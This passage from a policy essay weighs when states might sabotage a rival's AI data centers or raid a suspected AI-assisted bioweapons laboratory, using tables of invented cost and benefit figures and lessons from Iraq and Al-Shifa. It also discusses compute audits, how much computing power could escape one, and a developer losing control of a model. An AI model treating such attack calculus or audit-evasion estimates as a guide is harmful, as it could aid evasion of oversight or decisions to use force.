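The second official's estimate of *e* looks optimistic. Sabotage mild enough to avoid retaliation would probably destroy far less than 80 percent of a country's computing power, so the delay would be shorter than 11 months. The threshold rises to 47 percent if *e* is 0.1 and to 70 percent if *e* is 0.05.

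If analysts start out believing there is a 10 percent chance that progress has doubled, an alarm from Ho and colleagues' detector would raise that only to 23 percent, below even the original threshold of 28 percent. If doubled progress had a 50 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance of disaster by that route would be about 12 percent. A second, independent source could push the estimate past the threshold, but analysts would have to make sure the source was independent, which they failed to do with Iraq.

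Some people would pass the threshold for an attack without any warning, because they already think the AI race will probably end in disaster. They may be right, but their case then depends on a general forecast about AI, which learning more about one data center would hardly change.

### A suspected biological program in a weaker state

Now suppose a state with no nuclear weapons and few allies seems to be using AI to develop a biological weapon. Attacking it would be much less dangerous, but the evidence would probably be worse. A biological laboratory can be small, and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment. The state could download a model and run it on a few machines, so there might be no large data center to find. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection agency like the IAEA.

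Evidence that the laboratory uses AI would not help much either, since ordinary biologists also use it. An attacker would have to rely on informants, purchase records and samples. These kinds of evidence misled the United States about the mobile weapons plants Curveball described, and possibly about Al-Shifa. As before, the numbers below are invented.

| Raid on a suspected laboratory | *c* | *e* | *b* | Threshold |
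|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker is sure it has the right building | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 13% |
| There is an even chance that the work is somewhere else | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 24% |
| The raid might also release a dangerous pathogen | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 60% |

These thresholds are mostly lower than those for a nuclear-armed rival, but they rise quickly when there are doubts about the target or about what a raid might release.

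Hong and colleagues' results suggest that calling a weapons program "AI-assisted" might add little to a warning. If the program had a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon without AI, and AI improved its chances 1.4-fold, the figure would rise to 14 percent, just above the lowest threshold and well below the next. The ends of their range give 7 and 26 percent. A trial of beginners using old models is not a sound basis for planning a raid, but a government would also need evidence to assume that AI had made the program ten times as dangerous.

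A raid also has to be better than the alternatives. If the program depends on a commercial AI service, the company can cut off the program's access and give its records to investigators. Other governments can demand a site visit, which a weak state will find harder to refuse than China would. The low risk of bombing a weak state makes it tempting to act on thin evidence, much as the United States attacked Iraq while leaving North Korea alone.

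### Evidence that would change the answer

The best evidence about an AI project would come from inside it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power among kinds of work. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work within the company. If American and Chinese developers both did this, with evaluators the other country trusted, each government would have to guess much less about the other country's projects.

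*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more demanding audit, in which companies log what all their chips are doing. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. But if 6 percent of the computing power at a very large site such as Colossus 2 escaped the audit and ran at 40 percent of its top speed, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in three to six weeks.

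The case for sabotage would be stronger if such records showed AI rapidly improving itself with little human involvement, and if outsiders could confirm that the developer had lost control of a model. An attacker would still need reason to think that the dangerous work depended on one site and that copies elsewhere could not quickly replace it. The case would be weaker if a developer that had lost most of its computing power in an accident recovered within a few months. Evidence about retaliation will probably stay poor, because the rival's leaders may not themselves know how they would respond.

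Samples from a suspected biological weapons site would be more useful than almost any information about its computers, provided that independent laboratories could test the samples. The United States refused to allow such testing after its strike on Al-Shifa. Proof that the staff were working on ways to spread a pathogen as a weapon would also be strong evidence, since a vaccine maker doesn't need to do that. If an informant supplied the main claims, more than one intelligence service should question that person directly. A refusal to admit inspectors would add to the suspicion without proving it, since Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after it had destroyed its biological weapons.
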